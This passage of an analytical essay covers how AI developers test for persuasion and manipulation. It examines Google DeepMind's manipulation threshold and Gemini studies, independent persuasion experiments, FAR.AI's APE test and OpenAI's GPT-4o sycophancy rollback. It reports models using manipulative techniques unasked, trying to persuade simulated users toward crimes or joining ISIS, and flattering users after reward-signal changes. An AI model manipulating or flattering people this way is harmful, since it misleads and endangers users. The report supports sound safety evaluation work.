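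The gap exists within the manipulation domain too. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and manipulation doesn't have one, though CBRN and misalignment do. A model that talked many people into bad financial decisions might do significant but not severe harm and still pass. Google DeepMind says it may add lower levels for more risks as its threat models develop.

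### The test of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind first reported on the new threshold two months after announcing it, in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The testers measured how often the model tries to manipulate people (propensity) and how well it succeeds (efficacy). Because the threshold concerns what a model could do in the wrong hands, they relied mainly on efficacy to judge how close Gemini 3 Pro was to it.

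For the efficacy test they recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Of these, 421 talked with an AI model. The developers had told the model to win the person over to a particular position and had given it a set of optional manipulative techniques. This adversarial condition imitates a customer who sets the model up to manipulate people. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position.

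Everyone rated the strength and direction of their opinion before and afterwards. The testers also asked whether participants would donate to a related cause or sign a petition, since people may change their rating without being ready to act on their opinion. They then compared the odds of a change after a conversation with the odds after reading the flashcards.

Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, and the differences were statistically significant. It did not do significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results did not come near the alert threshold. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds a little below its main ones, to warn that a model may reach the main one before the next full assessment. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation threshold or any other, and released the model.

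The testers also measured propensity by counting how often each model used manipulative techniques in these conversations and in simulated ones where a second chatbot played the user. Gemini 3 Pro used these techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, both when told to persuade and when simply asked to help the user decide. The testers saw no sign that this made the newer model more effective, so the increase had no bearing on the threshold. They said they would keep monitoring the models' propensity to manipulate and explore further safeguards.

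Independent testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers.

The finding of no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't rule out a modest gain. Suppose 40% of people change their minds after talking to the older model, and 421 people talked to each model. An experiment of that size would have a good chance of detecting a rise to 50%, but would detect a rise to 45% only about a third of the time. Several modest gains in a row could go unnoticed if Google DeepMind compared each model only with the one before it, though the flashcards give it a fixed baseline.

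It is also hard to judge how reassuring the manipulation result is, because the report puts the score well below the alert threshold but doesn't give the threshold. The report's reasoning on cyberattack is easier to follow. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. The company then tested the model on 13 harder, more realistic challenges. The model completed none of them, and the company kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

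### Ten thousand participants in three countries

In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues published a much larger study of Gemini 3 Pro, which also describes the methods behind the release test. They recruited 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India) and ran nine experiments, one for each combination of country and subject (public policy, finance or health).

Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided cards. The others talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. For half of this group, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques, which they call explicit steering. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive the participant or make things up. This second set-up represents a business whose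 chatbot instructions look harmless and merely state what the business wants.

Afterwards the researchers checked whether participants who already leaned towards the model's side had become more convinced, and whether those who started on the other side had crossed the midpoint. They also offered everyone two ways to act on their final view, one of which cost money:

- On policy, participants could sign a petition, and could give up some of a bonus ($3 in the US) as a donation to a campaign group.
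- In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and stake an extra real bonus on their choice.
- On health, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could ask to see a health adviser, and trade some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious. Participants learned this at the end from a video and a written explanation, and had to pass a quiz to show they had understood.

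The table shows where the model did significantly better or worse than the cards.

| Subject | More convinced | Changed sides | Agreed to act | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Better with either kind of steering | Better with either kind | Better with either kind | No significant difference |
| Finance | Better with either kind, and best with explicit steering | Better with either kind | No significant difference | Better with either kind |
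| Health | Worse without explicit steering | Better with explicit steering | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Gemini 3 Pro was most effective in finance and least effective in health. This may be partly because the health cards, which presented reviews from a focus group, worked unusually well and left the model less room to beat them. The model's safety training on medical subjects may also have made it duller on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

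Outcomes also differed between countries on every measure in every subject. Of the 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference, while most of those between the UK and the US did not. On health and policy, Indian participants were more willing to act and to commit money, even though fewer of them became more convinced. The researchers conclude that a result from one subject or country may not carry over to another.

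That conclusion counts against the release test. All of its participants lived in the UK, and it measured petitions and donations, the actions the larger study used for public policy. The larger study found stronger effects in finance. Anyone judging whether Gemini 3 Pro is near the threshold "in identified high stakes contexts" would want results for all of those contexts, but the fuller results came out four months after the company's release assessment.

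### Manipulating more often without succeeding more often

The researchers also counted uses of eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, invented urgency and "othering", which means turning the listener against some group. There were too many conversations to read by hand, so they had a language model do the counting after checking its judgement against about 5,400 human ratings.

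Gemini 3 Pro used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies with explicit steering and 8.8% without it, so it sometimes manipulated people when nobody had asked it to. Yet the two groups of participants changed their minds and took action at about the same rate. In the policy experiments, the researchers detected no added influence from the extra manipulation.

People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it used othering or cast doubt on the person's surroundings, such as the information around them. No technique was significantly linked to what people did. The links with belief change are only correlations and could mislead, because the model might, for example, have appealed to guilt mostly with people who were already refusing to change their minds.

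A model that rarely uses manipulative techniques may still be very effective at manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues had hoped that frequent manipulation would go with successful manipulation, because a developer could then count the techniques in simulated conversations before release and skip most of the human trials. Counting is quick and inexpensive, but it can't be used to clear weak models, as easy biology questions once were. Anyone who wants to know whether a model can change people's minds still has to recruit people in several countries and test the model on several topics.

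The study also points to a problem with the threshold. Google DeepMind defined its domain narrowly to leave out honest persuasion, but its main test can't yet tell honest persuasion from manipulation. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a person who changes sides may have been manipulated or may have heard a good argument. In the group without explicit steering, more than nine in ten replies contained none of the eight techniques, and much of the effect in that group may well have been honest persuasion. In finance, people may have understood the funds better after discussing them.

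An experiment also cannot show severe harm, because causing it would be unethical. The researchers instead used small sums and invented products, and treated small effects as a sign of what might happen on a larger scale. They list other limits. The conversations were short, in text only, and used no personal information about the participant. The study did not cover mental health, companionship or romance. It tested the model as the manipulator, so it did not measure how useful the model would be to people who run influence campaigns.

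### Later Gemini models

In a post about the study, Google DeepMind (2026) describes these experiments as the foundation for how it tests its models, and says it will keep refining them. It has continued testing, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has 15 pages on harmful manipulation, compared with 12 on CBRN and 7 on cyberattack. The manipulation pages include threat models, an assessment against the threshold and a section on independent testing. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but Google DeepMind no longer seems to treat manipulation as an afterthought.

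Safeguards against manipulation have not had the same attention. The report's chapter on misuse safeguards covers how much misuse they address and how well they resist attempts to get around them. It has separate sections on cyberattack and on chemical and biological harm, but none on manipulation. This fits the framework, which asks for safeguards against a danger only once a model reaches the threshold for it.

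The framework also gives little direct reason to make models less willing to manipulate, because its threshold is about ability. Outside researchers have measured willingness with a test called APE, which checks whether a model will try to persuade a user on extreme topics. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus almost always tried on controversial topics and conspiracy theories, and tried less often on plainly harmful topics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* repeated the test in February 2026 and found that the GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. By then Google DeepMind had a manipulation threshold and OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its main framework, so a company's list of risk domains is evidently a poor guide to how its models behave.

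### Other developers

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, also tests for manipulation. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company assesses the abilities of its models under its own framework in three areas, which are CBRN, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. It reports these separately from its tests of how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it.

Anthropic bans political persuasion in its usage policy, and in April 2024 it published a study of how persuasive its models were. Akbulut and colleagues cite this study among the early work by developers.

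| Developer | Date | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024 | Studied its models' persuasiveness, and banned political persuasion in its usage policy |
| OpenAI, main framework | April 2025 | Removed persuasion, with its thresholds and tests |
| xAI | April 2026 | Assesses harmful manipulation alongside CBRN and cyberattack |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | One exploratory threshold, a recommended security level and general safeguards |
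| OpenAI, governance framework | May 2026 | Lists harmful manipulation without a threshold, and relies mostly on monitoring after release |

All three companies that published later documents in 2026 include manipulation in them, under nearly the same name, but they differ in what a bad result would lead to. At Google DeepMind, it would delay a release. OpenAI has not published what result would count as bad.

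### Testing before the response is ready

The neglect loop is not a strict rule. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation even though it had no safeguard designed for that risk and no evidence of a catastrophe to justify one.

Google DeepMind did have a planned response, since it set the threshold two months before the first report. The case therefore partly supports the view that plans come before tests. But the plan took little work, because the company wrote a new sentence and applied the procedure it already had for weapons and cyberattacks. In the earlier example of the two teams, the testing team should go ahead if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the safeguards team will act on the result. A general promise to hold back a dangerous model may be enough to raise the chance above 11%, even when nobody yet knows what the safeguards will be.

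Google DeepMind's researchers published a classification of manipulative techniques in 2024, more than a year before the threshold, and both the threshold and the tests built on it. The first work on the domain was therefore research that no framework required. A company that allocates all its testing effort by the decision-relevance rule would not have funded it, but one that also lets some of its researchers follow their own questions may get the evidence as a by-product.

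EU law may also have influenced Google DeepMind's decision. The EU's testing requirements had taken effect a month before the announcement, and the accompanying code of practice covers harmful manipulation. Flynn and colleagues credit the company's own research and don't mention the law, so its influence is a guess. If it was large, the decision is weaker evidence of what developers do without legal pressure.

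Either way, the loop is a tendency that a developer can resist with modest effort. OpenAI started with at least as much as Google DeepMind and gave it up. Both companies faced the same measurement problems, which led Google DeepMind to call its threshold exploratory and OpenAI to rethink its approach outside its main framework.

Google DeepMind's tests can also help other companies, because Akbulut and colleagues published their protocols and materials. Another developer could run the same experiments on its own unreleased models without inventing a method. It would learn little from the results for Gemini alone, since the effects in the study varied with the subject, the country and the instructions, and they presumably vary with the model.

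There has been less progress on the other half of the loop, from evidence to a response. When a result falls below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind's plan for manipulation stays as general as it was in September 2025. That is reasonable if a safeguard would take a few weeks to build. If it would take a year, the alert threshold has to give a year's warning, and the company has not published enough to show that the threshold would do so.

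## What independent research on AI persuasion has found

In 2025 and 2026, researchers outside the AI companies published experiments with more than 100,000 conversations in which AI models tried to persuade paid volunteers. The neglect loop depends on the claim that no evidence about a risk appears unless a developer tests for it, which is too strong for persuasion. It is less clear whether this evidence could lead a developer to plan a response, because the researchers measured opinions, while developers define severe harm by deaths and financial losses.

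### How far one conversation moves people

Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, led three of the main studies. The largest is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. They recruited 76,977 UK adults, and each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The model was instructed to persuade them to take one side. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

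The leading models of early 2025 shifted people's views by about 9 to 12 points in conversations that averaged nine minutes. A conversation shifted views 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers also looked for what makes a model more persuasive. They estimate that training a model with ten times the computing power would move people only another 1.6 points. Later training can add more. They built a program to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion, had the model draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one predicted to change it most. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The predicting program was a version of GPT-4o, but the researchers warn that people with limited computing power could use such techniques to build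 persuasive models outside the big developers' safeguards.

OpenAI's own updates made an even bigger difference. The GPT-4o of 27 March 2025 moved people 3.5 points further than the August version, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A company that tests for persuasion only when it launches a new model could miss a jump like this. Nineteen days after the newer version's date, OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework, though the timing may be a coincidence.

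Telling a model to give facts and evidence persuaded people more than any psychological strategy the researchers tried, and knowing personal details about the listener added less than half a point. But the settings that made models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

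People's views of the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election were harder to change. In an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that this raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Opponents of the candidate moved most. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. Lin's team found an effect of ten points or more on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. They also found an effect of around ten points among opposition voters before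 the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, so the small effect in the US presidential election is a poor guide to other national elections.

### AI against people who persuade for a living

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and compared them with political advertisements. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, a short video of a human advocate raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the models raised it by 20.3 on average. The models were also more persuasive than an advertisement on the minimum wage, though the figure for that advertisement came from an earlier study. A video of a minute or less is a weak comparison for a seven-turn conversation, and the researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

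Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments. Anthropic bans its customers from using them for political persuasion, but the models argued as instructed in all but one conversation.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a harder test, comparing AI with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations. The best of the humans were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI model.

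| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

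The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner had made more false claims. This complicates Google DeepMind's distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, because a listener can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, even without any intent to deceive on the model's part.

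The experiment resembles the trial Karnofsky proposed for a persuasion threshold, except that he also wanted to compare costs. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33 in pay. A model's replies would presumably cost far less, but that comparison leaves out the cost of finding someone willing to talk for 14 minutes.

The results are also hard to place on the scale OpenAI used until 2025. A model that beats champion debaters in text is above the medium level, but nobody knows how far it is from the high level, that of a "country-wide change agent".

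### Whether people act, and whether the effect lasts

A changed opinion matters more if the person acts on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

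The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions, but it was the worst for winning signatures. The researchers compared only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate link between the two effects. But they also found that opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who already did. A developer that measures only changes in opinion could therefore overlook a model that is good at getting supporters to act.

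In another experiment, AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

In September 2026 the researchers followed up with participants in the debater, canvasser and donation experiments. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

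These results partly support the view that people recover from persuasion, a view that may explain why OpenAI thought the domain did not fit its criteria. Opinions mostly return to what they were, but more slowly than in OpenAI's voice test, where the effect had almost disappeared within a week. None of these experiments covered repeated conversations over months, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether such conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

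### Doubts about the effect outside a survey

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The *Science* experiments, which were much larger, also found that tailoring adds little, but they found a clear benefit from conversation.

A more serious problem is that the experiments differed from the way voters usually meet political messages, which is while doing something else and with the option to ignore them. The researchers paid their participants, and in Lin's experiments, according to Nature Asia (2025), people knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Participants in the *Science* experiments seemed somewhat interested, since they could stop after two turns without losing their fee but stayed for seven on average, though they had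 already chosen to take a survey.

How many people see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in reach than in persuasiveness. Platforms can also block accounts they cannot verify. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, even though campaigns pay to show advertisements to huge audiences.

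Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, but these reports give little evidence of whether the conversations persuade people. A company that shuts down an influence operation can count its accounts and messages, but it usually can't see how many readers changed their minds. None of the research teams above measured the effect of a real AI campaign on an election result.

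The studies are independent of the AI companies but not fully independent of one another, because Lin also co-wrote the *Science* paper and Hackenburg's three teams share members. Chen, Kalla and Le, a separate team, agree that AI models are persuasive, but found that instructing GPT-5 to use information made it much less persuasive. The finding that AI models are persuasive is therefore fairly secure, but the explanation for it is less certain.

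### What models agree to argue for

The APE test, by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, checks whether a model will try to persuade a user, because nobody can ethically test whether it can talk volunteers into terrorism. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which uses 600 statements in six categories, from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. A second model plays a user who strongly disagrees with the statement, and a third judges whether the tested model is trying to persuade that user. People checked a sample of the third model's judgements and mostly agreed with them.

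Testing whether models try to persuade simulated users avoids harm to volunteers, and it detects attempts that fail with one listener but might succeed with another. It can't show how often they would succeed. In these tests, models that refused to help with a crime when asked directly would often try to persuade someone else to commit it, which revealed a gap in safety training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, tried to persuade a simulated user to join the terrorist group ISIS.

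In February 2026 the researchers reported on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the plainly harmful topics. They also refused 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control of AI, where earlier models had almost never refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request on the harmful topics, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With milder instructions it still tried 75% of the time, and the rate fell to about 25% when the researchers set it to reason for longer. Rates also varied widely between successive Gemini releases.

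### Whether publication changed anything

The GPT and Claude results improved after FAR.AI published its first test, but this does not prove that the test caused the improvement. FAR.AI did not report that either company had acted on its findings, and both may have improved their models through general safety training. Google had access to the same paper, and its next major model did worse. At most, publication may have helped at companies already inclined to fix the problem.

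OpenAI and Anthropic brought the rate close to zero, which shows that the problem is fixable. A developer therefore can't reasonably argue that a model must accept such requests to be useful.

FAR.AI's researchers also disagreed with Google DeepMind's interpretation of its own release test. In that test, the average odds that a participant would change their mind roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but the test had too few participants for the difference to be statistically significant. FAR.AI thinks the newer model probably was more persuasive. It could make this criticism only because the results were published.

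There is no sign that the persuasion experiments changed any company's framework. Google DeepMind attributed its manipulation threshold to its own research, and OpenAI cited legal requirements as the reason for the governance document that lists harmful manipulation.

### From points of opinion to deaths and dollars

Even the lower of OpenAI's two severity bars, in its governance document, is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. To get from a change in opinion to harm of that size, someone would need to know:

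1. how many people would have such a conversation
2. how much further it would move them than whatever they would otherwise have read or heard
3. how much of the effect would last until they had to decide something
4. how many would act on their new opinion
5. whether their actions would change an outcome, such as an election
6. how many deaths or how much damage would follow from that outcome.

The experiments help with the second, third and fourth items. An invented election shows how much the others matter. Suppose that 10 million people vote and a candidate is 100,000 votes behind. Every voter who switches sides closes the gap by two, so the campaign has to switch 50,000 people. Take a shift of 3 points, the top of Lin's average range for the US presidential election, and assume that each point raises the chance of a vote for the candidate by one percentage point. (This is generous, since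 someone who moves from 5 to 8 out of 100 will probably still vote the other way.)

The campaign would need about 1.7 million voters to talk to its chatbot on the eve of the election, or 5 million a month earlier, because only a third of the effect would last until election day. If it were 10,000 votes behind, about 170,000 conversations on the eve would be enough. AI persuasion could therefore plausibly decide a very close election if the other side did not use it too. The sixth item would still be missing, because someone would have to estimate what the winner would do that the loser would not have done.

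Severe harm could also come from a few people, and averages are of little use for measuring that risk. If researchers followed 77,000 users, about as many as in the *Science* experiments, and none turned to violence after talking to a model, the result would rule out only rates above about one in 26,000 by the usual statistical standard. At that rate, nearly 4,000 of 100 million users would turn to violence. A model could also do great damage by persuading one person in an important position, such as an employee who checks whether the model is safe.

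Biological risk involves a similar series of steps between a model's answer and thousands of deaths, and developers don't require testers to prove every step. They test whether a model would help a novice make a known weapon, and rely on experts and past outbreaks to estimate the damage the weapon could do. For persuasion, there is no accepted estimate of the later steps, so a strong result for a middle step doesn't lead developers to set a threshold.

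### Which part of the loop is left

Outside researchers have produced evidence on AI persuasion even where developers haven't tested for it, at least for short text conversations about ordinary politics with released models. But the evidence comes late. Chen, Kalla and Le launched their first experiment in August 2025, then ran a second in November because newer models had already come out. The debater and canvasser experiments included Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by October 2026 Google DeepMind was reporting on Gemini 4. Outsiders usually can't study a model before its release, and they don't have the usage records that would show how many people have long political conversations with it.

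The link between evidence and a planned response has held up better. If OpenAI had no threshold for manipulation mainly because evidence was missing, the results of 2025 should have led it to set at least a provisional one, but its governance document of May 2026 has none. This is an imperfect check on OpenAI's motives, because researchers showed that models are persuasive, but OpenAI's criteria also require a plausible route to severe harm. OpenAI has not published what result would persuade it that such a route exists.

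## The same pattern in chatbot flattery, industrial chemicals and newborn screening

For some time, people had neither a test nor a response in three cases other than persuasion: flattery by ChatGPT, industrial chemicals in the United States, and rare diseases in newborn babies. Evidence eventually arrived in each case, and people had to decide what to do with it.

### Flattery by GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, ten days after removing persuasion from its main framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

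Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec already had an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic. But the company had no rule for what to do if a new version was sycophantic. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

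OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but nobody had built a release test for either. OpenAI also hadn't told the experts who try out each model by hand to look for sycophancy. The case fits the neglect loop, but OpenAI doesn't say it skipped the test because nobody would have acted on a bad score, and simple oversight would also explain it.

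The flattering version scored better on OpenAI's other measurements. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

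Before the release, OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users. The group liked the update, but the test counted thumbs-up clicks, as the training had, so it was likely to reward the same fault. OpenAI's data favoured the wrong choice, whereas the seller in the earlier pricing example simply learned nothing from its sales data.

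Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against good scores and happy users and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The company had some evidence of a problem before the release, but nobody had decided in advance how much a tester's unease should count.

Better evidence came from the public's usage and feedback, which OpenAI watched over the weekend. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

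OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them well and the A/B results look good. It said it was adding a sycophancy test to its release process and would explain even small updates. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, published that August, OpenAI reported its first sycophancy scores. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better).

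OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. The same way of measuring the problem therefore helped both to detect and to reduce it, which took much less work than building a separate safeguard would have. The drawback is that a model trained on a score will tend to do well on similar scores, so an early measurement on real conversations is more convincing. In that measurement, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users compared with GPT-4o.

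This case meets the trap conditions fairly well. A test and a response were worthwhile together, since both proved feasible within months. Outsiders could not supply the evidence in time because they had no access to the update before hundreds of millions of people did. OpenAI acted within three days of seeing clear evidence, so a lack of evidence was probably the main obstacle. But it acted in public, under pressure from its users. A bad score seen only by its staff might have had less effect, just as the testers' unease did.

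Flattery is much easier to detect and fix than manipulation. People can notice it within a few messages and complain, which victims of slow manipulation rarely do. OpenAI could also undo most of the damage by restoring the old model. A less sycophantic chatbot is arguably a better product, whereas a less persuasive one might be worse at explaining things.

### Tests for emotional reliance

After the rollback, OpenAI said that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Such use could lead to emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of other people, their own well-being or their obligations. Emotional reliance is closer to manipulation than flattery is, because it develops slowly and the user may welcome it.

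OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 without a test for emotional reliance, explaining in the system card that such problems were hard to measure, partly because they seemed to be rare. It had a test by October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Even at that low rate, 500 million users would include 750,000 such people.

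The company developed the test and the response together. Staff defined the kinds of harm, looked for them in real conversations, and checked the definitions with clinicians. They then trained the model on better replies and tested it again. More than 170 clinicians helped with this and related mental health work, for example by writing ideal answers or rating replies. When several clinicians rated the same reply, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so even expert judgement is a rough standard.

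OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the 15 August version of GPT-5 followed OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance 50.7% of the time and the 3 October version 97.6% of the time. The test did not exist when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran it on that version retrospectively. For seven weeks the company had therefore offered a model with a large fault that it could not measure, and it fixed most of the fault soon after it had a test.

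In November 2025, OpenAI confirmed in the system card for GPT-5.1 that the test was now part of its safety review before release. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the card gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the new tests contained. Outsiders can therefore see the scores but can hardly judge whether the test is good.

OpenAI later replaced the fixed conversations with simulated users who respond to the model over a long exchange. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives the share of each model's messages that followed the policy.

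| Model | Emotional reliance | Mental health | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 85.7% | 75.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 95.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 82.0% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 99.1% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in all three areas, and OpenAI released it anyway. The scores come from a later comparison, so they may differ from what OpenAI saw when it decided to release the model. OpenAI regularly tests for emotional reliance but has not published a score that would block a release. The same card has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the result.

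In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to ChatGPT after its measurements disagreed. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, compares the new version of Sol with the model it replaced. The score for emotional reliance went from 98.9% to 96.1%, which OpenAI considered comparable, but the score for self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the update because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users, and it promised to keep monitoring. This was a better decision than the one in April 2025, because the trials looked for bad replies and not only for satisfied users, but good data from users still outweighed a warning from another test.

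The August card also introduced tests for users under 18, for whom OpenAI has stricter rules. ChatGPT should not engage in romantic role-play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The new models scored about 92% to 93% on emotional reliance for this group, about the same as their predecessors. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all these areas, for both adults and teenagers.

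These tests check whether the model's replies follow OpenAI's policy. They don't measure whether people become dependent on the model, which would require following real users for months. A model could score 99% and still have many dependent users if the policy overlooked the kind of reply that makes people dependent.

### Industrial chemicals

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control chemicals that pose an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. When the EPA began its reviews in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already on the market, and companies could go on selling them without testing them.

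To make a company test a chemical, the EPA had to issue a formal rule. It first had to find that existing data were insufficient, and either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made it in large quantities and it reached many people or the environment. A finding of possible risk required some evidence of toxicity, which the test was meant to supply. The other finding depended on production and exposure figures, which the companies held.

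The EPA had no clear response ready either. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Toxic Substances* that the agency had not defined the levels of risk at which it would start to regulate a chemical. Courts could also overturn its regulations. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. Two years later a federal court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy.

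A 1990 GAO report found that the EPA had obtained complete test data for only six chemicals since the law was passed, and had not finished assessing those. By 2006, according to GAO, the agency had required tests of fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals, or about 0.3%. GAO also noted in 2005 that companies did not have to test new chemicals before submitting them for review unless a test rule applied.

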